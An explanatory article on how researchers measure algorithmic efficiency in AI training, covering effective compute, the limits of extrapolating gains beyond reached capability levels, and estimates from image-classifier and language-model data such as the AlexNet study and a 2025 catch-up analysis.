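# Measuring AI algorithmic efficiency at capability levels no model has reached

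## What does it mean for AI training to become more efficient?

An AI training method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less computation to produce a system of a given ability. Much of the progress in AI since 2012 came from bigger and more expensive computing clusters. Much of the rest came from better methods, and algorithmic efficiency is the usual measure of that part. Estimates of it help forecasters predict when AI systems will reach particular abilities and judge how soon smaller developers can copy what the largest ones have built.

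### Compute, recipe and level

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes a large body of text in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly after each one so that the model predicts the text a little better. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed.

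As a rule of thumb, the total FLOP needed to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Numbers this large are easier to handle as powers of ten. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so a factor of a million is six OOMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) groups models by the compute that went into them, from about 10^23 FLOP to a few times 10^26, a range of about three and a half OOMs.

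The *recipe* is the algorithms and data with which developers train a model, whatever the amount of compute. It includes the architecture (how the parameters combine to produce an output), the rule for adjusting them, the choice and cleaning of the text, and the decision whether to spend extra compute on a larger model or on more text. One recipe can serve for models of many sizes. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models are a case: Ho, Denain and their co-workers treat them as one recipe at several scales. The usual name for improvement in recipes is "algorithmic progress", but a writer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress", on the ground that better data may account for most of the gains. (The newsletter carries its writers' own views, not the organisation's.)

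Here, "a given ability" means a *capability level*, which is a particular score on a particular test or on an index that combines many tests. The score might be a model's average error in predicting the next word, or the share of programming problems it solves. The *frontier* is the highest capability level that any model has reached by a given date.

### Why researchers hold the score fixed

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by the resources they use. Two sorting programs produce the same sorted list, so the one that uses fewer operations is better. Training has no such end point, because a longer run usually gives a slightly better model. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) therefore picks a score and measures how much compute each method needed to reach it. The score is that of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set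 off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that score, based on converting the units in the table OpenAI published with the result. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed about 6 × 10^15. Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, calculated that the compute requirement had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years.

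They could instead have fixed the compute and compared scores, but they objected that points on a test are a poor unit. A rise from 89% to 94% accuracy and a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% are both five points, yet the first removes a little under half of a model's errors and the second removes all but about one in five hundred. A ratio of FLOP means the same thing for images, translation or chess. That is a good reason to choose it as the unit, but a saving in compute is not always what people want to know.

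Such a count also covers only part of the work. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, leaving out the failed attempts and experiments behind the training recipe. Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors stopped at the end of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they left out later steps such as fine-tuning the model for particular tasks or prompting it to reason step by step.

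### The curve, the gain and effective compute

Researchers can compare training recipes by using each one to train models of several sizes, then plotting each model's score against its training compute. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with each step to the right representing ten times as much compute. Each recipe produces a rising curve, which simple treatments draw as a straight line. A better recipe's curve lies further to the left because it reaches every score with less compute. The horizontal distance between two recipes' curves is the improvement in efficiency.

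Written out, for a capability level L:

**efficiency gain at L = compute the old recipe needs to reach L ÷ compute the new recipe needs to reach L**

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain**

A training recipe that gets the same result as an old recipe with half the compute has an efficiency gain of 2. Effective compute is the compute the old recipe would need to match the new recipe's result.

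Suppose developers have an old training recipe, A, and a newer one, B, and score every model on the same test. Models trained with A score 40 after 10^24 FLOP and 50 after 10^25 FLOP, the largest run anyone has done with A. Models trained with B score 40 after 10^23 FLOP, 50 after 10^24 and 60 after 10^25.

| Score | Compute with recipe A (FLOP) | Compute with recipe B (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
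| 40 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10× |
| 50 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10× |
| 60 | no run | 10^25 | no measurement |

The gain is tenfold at scores of both 40 and 50. An analyst would multiply the compute of B's largest run by 10 and say that it had 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, meaning that recipe A would need 10^26 FLOP to score 60. Nobody has trained a model with recipe A at that size, so the calculation assumes that the gain measured at 40 and 50 also holds at 60.

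The same example fits a formula that Ho, Denain and their co-workers apply to real models:

**score = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k is the slope, the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. (They use natural logarithms and an index of many benchmarks; this example uses base ten and a single test for simplicity.) Recipe A has k = 10 and b = −200, so it scores 10 × 24 − 200 = 40 at 10^24 FLOP. Recipe B has the same k but b = −190, so it scores 10 points higher at the same compute. Recipe A would need one OOM more compute to gain those 10 points, so B's line lies one OOM to the left of A's. In general, the efficiency gain is 10 raised to the power (change in b ÷ k). This formula assumes the two lines are parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and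 defines the gain as a function of compute, so it can vary with scale.

OpenAI's summary of the AlexNet result compares effective compute to money adjusted for inflation. A FLOP in 2019 accomplished more than a FLOP in 2012, as a dollar's value changes from year to year. The comparison is useful as long as readers remember that every such figure is relative to a particular older training recipe. Hernandez and Brown made their baseline explicit by asking readers to imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched the systems of 2018. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped that question because nobody could observe the answer.

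"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain. The paper rightly labels the estimate as more speculative than the rest of its results, since the 25 comes from image classifiers at AlexNet's level and the 300,000 from much larger systems, many of them built for other tasks.

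### The same result for less, or a better result for the same

The shift from A's curve to B's can be read along either axis. Along the horizontal axis, B reaches a score of 40 with a tenth of the compute that A needs. Along the vertical axis, B scores 50 with 10^24 FLOP, while A scores 40. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first change an "access effect", because more developers can then afford a given level of performance, and the second a "performance effect", because each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget. The paper counts in dollars and so includes the effect of cheaper chips, but the same reasoning applies to FLOP.

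Both effects come from the same change of recipe, but you need to know the slope of the curve to work out the size of one from the other. In the invented example, a tenfold saving is worth 10 points because k is 10. If k were 2, it would be worth 2 points. Close to the top of a scale, it may be worth almost nothing. Pilz and his co-authors mention programs that recognise handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A more efficient recipe still makes them cheaper to train, but there is hardly any accuracy left to gain.

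Developers use efficiency gains both to match existing performance at a lower cost and to build better models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of each from OpenAI's models. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave similar performance at a lower cost, whereas the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gave a better model at the same cost or a higher one. Developers are generally much more excited by better models, and they tend to use the most powerful model they have.

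The two readings can differ widely in the case of distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The writer in the Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. The usual count treats this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The same writer points out that if the largest existing run is 10^25 FLOP, distillation shifts the curve to the left without giving anyone a more capable model at 10^25 FLOP.

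Most published measurements are of savings, the reduction in compute needed to reach a given score. Researchers measure savings by comparing the estimated compute behind an old model and a newer model with a similar score. Forecasters want to predict the improvement, the gain in capability a developer will get from its largest training budget, using a recipe that may not exist yet. They usually estimate this by converting measured savings, because there is no older result to compare with at the frontier.

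The hypothesis of a *software intelligence explosion* is the forecast that depends most on this conversion. It begins with AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers. Those systems would find better recipes, which would yield more capable systems or more copies of equally capable ones, and these would find further improvements even faster. Progress would then accelerate even if the stock of chips never grew. But easy improvements run out first, so Forethought's analysis focuses on whether the feedback is strong enough to outpace those diminishing returns. With the hardware fixed, a developer cannot keep raising scores with ever larger runs, so a climb far past today's frontier has to come from better results at roughly the same compute. For that reason, Ho, Denain and their co-workers consider the fixed-budget reading especially important here. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*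 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level, and the central feedback loop in its model runs from efficiency to capability and back. A tenfold saving matters in that loop only to the extent that it makes the next system a better researcher. By the paper's rough calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

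## Why can an efficiency gain be observed only at a level already reached?

An efficiency gain is the ratio between the amounts of compute two training recipes need to reach the same capability level, so observing the gain means observing both amounts. The only way to observe how much a recipe needs is to train larger and larger models with it until one reaches that level. The gain can therefore be observed only at a level that both recipes have already reached.

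For any pair of recipes, either both have reached a given level, only the new one has, or neither has. The invented recipes A and B from the previous section illustrate all three cases. The largest run of each used 10^25 FLOP, with A scoring 50 and B scoring 60.

| Score | Who has reached it | What the runs show about the gain | What it would take to observe the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both recipes | 10× | Nothing more |
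| 60 | Only B | More than 1× | A larger run with A |
| 70 | Neither recipe | Nothing | Larger runs with both |

The gain is unobservable only at the score of 70. Each recipe needs more than 10^25 FLOP to reach that score, and nobody knows how much more, so the gain is the ratio of two unknown numbers. It might be 1,000, or it might be less than 1 if A needs less compute than B to reach 70. Once a model trained with B scores 70, researchers will know how much compute B needs, but not how much A needs.

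Nobody has observed the efficiency gain at a score of 60, but someone could. Anyone with 10^26 FLOP available could train a model with A and see what it scores. Nobody does, because the same compute would give a score of 70 with B, if B's line continues. A developer would be giving up about ten points to learn about a recipe it has already abandoned. The exception is a recipe that would never reach 60 with any amount of compute, for which the gain could not be observed.

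### What a failed run establishes

The "more than 1×" in the table comes from A's failure. A's largest run used 10^25 FLOP and fell short of 60. Provided that extra compute never lowers the score, A needs more than 10^25 FLOP, while B needed 10^25. In general:

**gain at L > compute of the old recipe's largest failed attempt at L ÷ compute the new recipe needed to reach L**

This is a lower bound on the gain, with no upper bound. A run of A at 10^26 FLOP that scored 57 would raise the lower bound to 10×, and one at 10^27 FLOP that scored 59 would raise it to 100×, but the gain would still be unknown. The calculation does not use the tenfold gain at a score of 50, so that gain cannot be used to fill in the row for 60.

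If an older model never reached a capability level, its training compute gives only a lower bound on the efficiency gain there, and that bound can be very low. For their AlexNet study, Hernandez and Brown retrained VGG-11, a 2014 image classifier that finished training at 86.8% on the test where AlexNet finished at about 79%. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy AlexNet could reach, and about 1.4 times as much at AlexNet's final accuracy. Its full training run took roughly ten times the compute of AlexNet's, judging by the number of passes each made through the data. AlexNet's failure to reach 86.8% therefore shows only that the gain at that level is above 0.1×. This leaves open whether a larger AlexNet could have reached 86.8% with less compute than VGG-11, which would make VGG-11 a step backwards in efficiency, or whether AlexNet could not have reached it at any size.

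Other fields have the same problem and sometimes handle it by recording a lower bound as if it were the measured value. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark for commercial solvers, programs that look for the best plan under a set of constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi and so had a commercial reason to show rapid progress, collected 1,892 such problems and timed successive releases of the software on fixed hardware. He stopped any search after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and if the program had not found the best plan by then he recorded 30,000 seconds, though the true time could have been much longer. Older programs probably hit the limit more often, which makes them look faster than they were, so the speed-up Bixby found (a doubling every 13 months over 21 years) is likely too low.

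Hernandez and Brown point out that their measurement was different because they started measuring only after somebody had demonstrated the capability. Every figure in the AlexNet comparison is therefore the compute actually used to train a model. But the comparison starts with AlexNet's success, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed.

### When the old recipe levels off

The straight line through A's results at 40 and 50 reaches 60 at 10^26 FLOP. Other curves pass through the same two results. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the distance between A's score and 60. At 10^24 FLOP the distance is 20 points, so A scores 40. At 10^25 it is 10 points, so A scores 50. Everything anyone has observed about A fits this curve exactly as well as it fits the straight line. The two disagree about the runs nobody has made:

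| Score | Compute B needs (FLOP) | Gain if A's line stays straight | Gain if A levels off towards 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10^24 | 10× | 10× |
| 55 | 10^24.5 | 10× | about 32× |
| 57.5 | 10^24.75 | 10× | about 180× |
| 60 | 10^25 | 10× | no finite value |

On the levelling curve, A would need 10^27 FLOP to score 57.5, and no amount of compute would bring it to 60, so the ratio at 60 has no finite value. One run of A at 10^26 FLOP would tell the two curves apart, since A would score 55 on the levelling curve and 60 on the other. But if it scored 55, researchers would know only that the gain at 60 exceeds 10×. They cannot tell from failed runs whether a recipe needs a million times more compute to reach a score or can never reach it.

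AlexNet's own training gives a sense of how fast the ratio can grow near the top of a curve. According to Hernandez and Brown, the network reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If training had stopped at 62 passes, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This curve comes from a single run, not a series of ever larger models, but the effect is the same. The old recipe uses a lot of compute to gain its last few points, which increases the measured efficiency gain of its successors.

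Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) warn in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured gain depends on the level chosen. An easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A hard target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress, since the early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best current ones. They calculate that the pace of progress in the AlexNet study could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target. An efficiency gain quoted without its level is therefore incomplete, and if the old recipe never reached that level, the figure relies on an assumption about how the recipe would have improved with more compute.

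The same difficulty produces an apparent contradiction in writing about new paradigms, meaning changes of method so deep that they alter how capability grows with compute. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* considers two ways to fit thirty years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a single year. One is an efficiency gain of 30 OOMs. The other, which the report considers likelier, is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". Taken literally, this phrase contradicts the definition of effective compute, which is counted in the old recipe's FLOP and so rises whenever capability does. If no amount of compute in the old paradigm would match the new result, effective compute has become infinite.

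The size of an efficiency gain depends on which recipe's compute is the unit. Suppose that in a new paradigm, each doubling of compute improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today, and that researchers then make training within that paradigm 100 times more efficient, which equals six to seven doublings. This gain is two OOMs in the new paradigm's compute, but six or seven thousandfold increases, or about 20 OOMs, in today's compute. If today's recipes level off below the new results, no amount of today's compute would match them, so the gain can't be measured in that unit. A forecast of "ten OOMs of effective compute" therefore means little unless the recipe is specified, and the unit becomes less meaningful the further the forecast goes beyond that recipe's best result.

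### The progress that a first success contains

OpenAI's public table of efficiency records lists AlexNet with a reduction factor of 1. The earliest entries for a stricter image target and for two translation targets also have a factor of 1. The first factor must be 1 because the method compares later systems with the first one listed for each target. These first systems were some of the most important of the decade, but their factors don't reflect the achievement of reaching a target first.

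Hernandez and Brown knew this. Their thought experiment about scaling up the models of 2012, applied to the models before AlexNet, implies that AlexNet itself greatly reduced the compute needed for AlexNet-level performance. They did not estimate this reduction because it was less tractable than the comparison they made. The OpenAI summary adds that by the time a capability is first built, algorithmic breakthroughs may have reduced the resources it requires from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

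Hernandez and Brown use the board game Go as an example. DQN, a system from 2013, learned to play simple Atari video games. They suggest that scaling it up to the level of AlphaGo, which beat top human players a few years later, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. They also consider the extreme case, in which the old method is brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Compared with that, the ideas that made a modern capability possible reduced the compute needed by an astronomically larger factor than any reduction observed since. Hernandez and Brown conclude that new capabilities probably make up a larger share of progress than the gains they measured, and that 44× may strongly underestimate the progress in image classification. They think new capabilities might represent a further factor of 100 or more.

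The direction of the argument is persuasive, but the sizes are guesses, as the wording ("could easily", "might") indicates, and they depend heavily on the starting point. Almost any method compared with brute force gives a ratio too large to be meaningful. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of quoting a ratio.

However, a new record need not involve any gain in efficiency. VGG-11 went well past AlexNet with about ten times the compute, but it was less efficient at every level where they could be compared. The OpenAI summary describes a two-stage pattern in which a new capability typically takes a large amount of compute to reach, and refinements then greatly reduce the compute needed. If a record was reached that way, much of the advance came from more compute rather than a better recipe. For any particular record,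 only the missing run of the older recipe would show how much each contributed.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different quantities, and much confusion comes from treating an estimate of one as an estimate of the other. *Catch-up progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the rise in the highest reachable capability that comes from better recipes rather than more compute.

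Catch-up progress can be measured. With models' release dates, scores, and estimated compute, a researcher can track the least compute used by any model at or above a chosen score. Estimates of the rate still vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a published range of 3× to 60× a year. Catch-up is the right quantity for that paper's purpose. If a rule applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and a dangerous capability takes less compute to reach every year, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually the training fits on small clusters that nobody monitors.

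Forecasts of how fast the best systems will improve depend on frontier progress. To know how much of B's score of 60 is due to its recipe, you need to know what A would have scored with more compute. Suppose someone does this missing run and A reaches 60 with 10^26 FLOP. The gain at 60 is now an observed 10×, but it is also a catch-up measurement, because it compares the compute two recipes used to reach the same level. Had someone in 2012 scaled up the methods of that year until they matched the systems of 2018, the later systems would have been catching up with a six-year-old result. Each time someone makes such a comparison, the level is no longer one that only the new recipe has reached, and the gain at the next level B reaches is still unobserved.

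The catch-up rate could be higher or lower than the frontier rate. It could be higher because once a model has reached a level, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs, and it helps them to know that the level is attainable. The first developer to reach it has neither advantage. DistilBERT, from the previous section, is an extreme case, with a large saving and no advance at the frontier. The catch-up rate could be lower if extra compute helps less and less near the top of the curve. Reaching the next level with the old recipe would then take an enormous amount of compute, so a better recipe would save more there than its savings at lower levels suggest. VGG-11 had no saving at any level it shared with AlexNet but reached a much higher final score, so a catch-up figure below 1× does not rule out a better final result. It is unclear how much of that result came from VGG-11's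 greater compute.

There may be more room to increase capability with the same compute than to reach the same capability with less. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that training efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from the day AI systems can automate AI research. Its footnotes explain that this estimate is for gains in capability from the same compute. The room to reduce compute at the same capability could be much smaller, because nobody will train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single pass through its network. The largest historical gain the report found was about two OOMs in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, the 2019 language model. That gain was a compute saving at a level already reached, so it does not limit how much more capability the same compute could produce. It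 also does not support the estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs, which the report's caveats single out as an especially uncertain assumption.

### Is this any different from ordinary forecasting?

Gains at the frontier can be forecast before anyone observes them, just as people predict next year's harvest and next year's chips tolerably well. Recipe A's score at 10^26 FLOP lies one OOM past its largest run, and extending the straight line is a sensible first guess. The same extrapolation is much harder to justify for a level that would take A to 10^40 FLOP, 15 OOMs past that run.

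Anyone can check an ordinary forecast once its date arrives, but a claim about frontier progress often has no such date. On Ho and colleagues' index of many benchmarks, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Continuing that trend gives a score of around 4.4 in October 2028, which anyone with the benchmark results can check then. Ho and colleagues also estimate that better recipes alone, at fixed compute, would raise scores by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. A score of 4.4 in 2028 would not confirm 0.3 over 0.1, because it would reflect both new recipes and extra compute. To separate the two effects, as a forecast of a software intelligence explosion requires, somebody would have to train a model with the recipes of 2025 and the compute of 2028.

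The more practical objection is that small experiments can replace the giant one. Researchers can train both recipes at several small sizes, measure the gain at each capability level that both reach, and see whether it is steady, growing or shrinking. Much of this is right, since each of those gains is a real observation and a widening gap would be an early sign that the old recipe is levelling off. Researchers can also test the method by predicting the result of a medium-sized run from the small ones before they make it. Hernandez and Brown recommended something similar for capabilities that would be too expensive to check directly, which was to fit a curve to the runs that are feasible and use it to estimate how much compute an older model would have needed.

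Small runs, however, reach only low levels. No matter how many of them compare A and B, the gain at 60 still has to be extrapolated from gains at lower scores. Small experiments can even rank the recipes in the wrong order. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took a 1989 image-recognition network and replaced it with a miniature Vision Transformer, a much later design, using the same amount of compute. The newer design performed poorly, although networks of its type went on to be among the best at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues, who compare old and new language model designs through small training runs, estimate a total gain of 3,360× over an older type of network called an LSTM, and they describe that figure as an extrapolation.

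## How fast does the compute needed for an already reached level fall?

Below the frontier, nobody has to guess how an old recipe would behave at a larger scale. If one model reached a score in 2023 and another reached it in 2025, the ratio of their training compute is an observed gain. Researchers turn such observations into a yearly rate with a direct method, which the Epoch AI newsletter nicknames "lines on a graph":

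1. Choose a capability level.
2. List the models that reach it, with each one's release date and estimated training compute.
3. Keep a model only if it used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.

If the line falls by s OOMs a year, then:

**yearly reduction in compute = 10^s**

**halving time in months ≈ 3.6 ÷ s**

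A slope of 1 is therefore a tenfold reduction every year, or a halving every 3.6 months. The least compute to date cannot rise, so the method never gives a yearly rate of reduction below 1×. Underestimates of compute also distort the result more than overestimates, because a model with a badly underestimated compute sets a record and changes the fitted line, while one with an overestimate usually drops out at step 3.

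### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown got their 44× for AlexNet-level accuracy by running this procedure, mostly on open-source versions of popular image classifiers. Five later networks set a record:

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes through the data | Saving from cheaper passes | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
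| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed far fewer training passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations. VGG-11 is missing from the table because it used more compute than AlexNet. The compute needed halves every 16 months on the fitted line, which is a fall of about 1.7× a year.

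Hernandez and Brown also found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, fell 10× in four years, halving every 17 months. For machine translation, it fell 61× in three years. The fastest case was OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, which OpenAI retrained two months later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the reduction over a full year would be more than 15,000×, but the pace shouldn't be expected to last that long. Hernandez and Brown put this result in a different regime from the others because it was one group's work over a short time.

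Tuning affects the measurement too. AlexNet was the only network in the study tuned for AlexNet's accuracy; the designers of the later ones aimed for higher final scores. At first, many of the later networks reached the target on the 31st pass through the training data, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful change in final accuracy. A laboratory that wanted to train an AlexNet-level classifier with as little compute as possible would probably have tuned further, so 44× is likely an underestimate for that level.

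The choice of level matters much more when the level is high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for five accuracy targets on the same ImageNet pictures, counting only a model's single best guess. AlexNet gets about 63% right by that measure. The last column converts their halving times into yearly rates.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
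| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The rate hardly changes between 60% and 80% accuracy. This agrees with Hernandez and Brown, who had worried about the choice of level and were surprised to find nearly the same halving time for AlexNet-level and ResNet-50-level performance. The rate jumps at 88%, just above the roughly 87% that the best models of the time reached without extra training data. A rate measured at the limit of what models can do describes progress at that limit rather than across the field.

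The level does not explain every disagreement, though. Near AlexNet's accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. One likely reason is that Erdil and Besiroglu took scores and compute from the original publications and left out re-implementations. A 2012 network retrained with modern tools may benefit from years of software improvements, which would make the old recipe look better than it was.

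### Language models, 2023 to 2025

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, is the largest application of the direct method to language models. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries. He took scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which at the time averaged ten widely used tests. His main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates "Confident" or "Likely".

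He set thresholds at every fifth point from 5 to 65 and put each model into the bucket for each threshold it met. The record-setters are the models that remain after step 3, including the first model in each bucket.

| Score of at least | Models | Record-setters | From first to last record | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
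| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 5 August – 10 September 2025 | 2.1× |
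| 55 | 6 | 2 | 5 August – 22 September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 5 August – 29 September 2025 | 5.7× |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | 29 September 2025 | none |

The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also weighted each bucket by how much he trusted it, and the weighted mean is 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. The weighted mean is higher largely because of the bucket at 45, which contributes about 30% of it. Without that bucket, the same calculation gives about 25× a year. The median is the better summary because that bucket barely affects it.

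GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 at the bottom of the table, because weaker models from before 2023 mostly lack a compute estimate or a score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 in November 2022 but has no compute estimate. Those four lines therefore start from a model much better than the lowest thresholds require, which probably makes the later fall in compute look steeper. Scher gave the lowest buckets less weight for this reason.

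Other subsets of the data give similar results. With only the "Confident" estimates, the median is 13× and the weighted mean 47×. With every model that has any estimate, they are 70× and 55×. After taking the earlier literature into account, Scher estimates about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×. He had previously believed the rate was about 3×, the regression estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors, which covers only pre-training. Readers who quote 60× as Scher's finding are quoting his highest headline figure, which matches the upper end of the range in *The Closing Window*.

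As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb from the first section, plus 10% for later training stages, gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The newer model scores higher with about an eleventh of the compute. At a 60× yearly rate, a saving of that size would take 7.1 months.

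One pair of models from one developer cannot establish a rate, but the compute saving is large and the estimates are unusually good, since Alibaba published most of the inputs. But the newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasons at length before it answers. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. Not all of the gain depends on this reasoning, because the two models' base versions, which do not reason this way, are very close in ability.

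### What happens at the top of the table

The highest bucket contains two models, and only one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, set a record, so it has no slope. The three buckets below it each have two record-setters, released five to eight weeks apart. The slopes imply that the second model in each pair used only 7% to 27% less compute than the first. That difference is probably smaller than the error in the estimates, so the rates of 2.1×, 11× and 5.7× are very weak evidence about progress.

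The less certain compute estimates make matters much worse. They add Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released on 9 July 2025, and the yearly reductions in the top four buckets become:

| Score of at least | Main analysis | With less certain estimates added |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1× | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 55 | 11× | 2.2 × 10^9 |
| 60 | 5.7× | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| 65 | none | 2.1 × 10^9 |

The Epoch AI newsletter shows how comparing models from two developers can exaggerate the rate at which compute requirements fall. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, but the two companies had worked in parallel and xAI had simply used more compute. Treating this fivefold difference between developers as one month of progress would imply a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

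To get a yearly rate from any two models, an analyst raises the ratio of their compute to the power of one year divided by the time between their releases. If the estimated ratio is wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 for models released two years apart, 4 for models released six months apart, and 4,096 for models released one month apart.

The direct method is therefore less reliable near the frontier. Few models have reached a new level, they reached it recently, and the first may have got there by using a lot of compute. Grok 3 was the first model in the 45 bucket, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much lower compute estimate. Scher notes that the field did not make an order of magnitude of progress in that week. He gave the top four buckets zero weight in his weighted mean, so the 60× figure covers only levels from 5 to 45,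 while the best model in his data scored above 65. Waiting would fix the problem for any particular level, because more models would reach it over a longer period, but by then the frontier would have advanced.

### The objections and Scher's replies

One critic of the study argued that its results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think were trained with huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. The critic said that catching up with those models is easy and catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is harder, so the two rates should be kept separate. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong but pointed out that this was a large drop from removing two data points.

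Scher also refitted each line with one record-setting model removed at a time. Most buckets kept a steep slope whichever model he left out, but the rate for the bucket at 10 ranged from about 1.15× to 10 million× a year. Errors in the compute database had also distorted a first version of the analysis, which produced rates around 200× because the compute estimates for a couple of small models were far too low.

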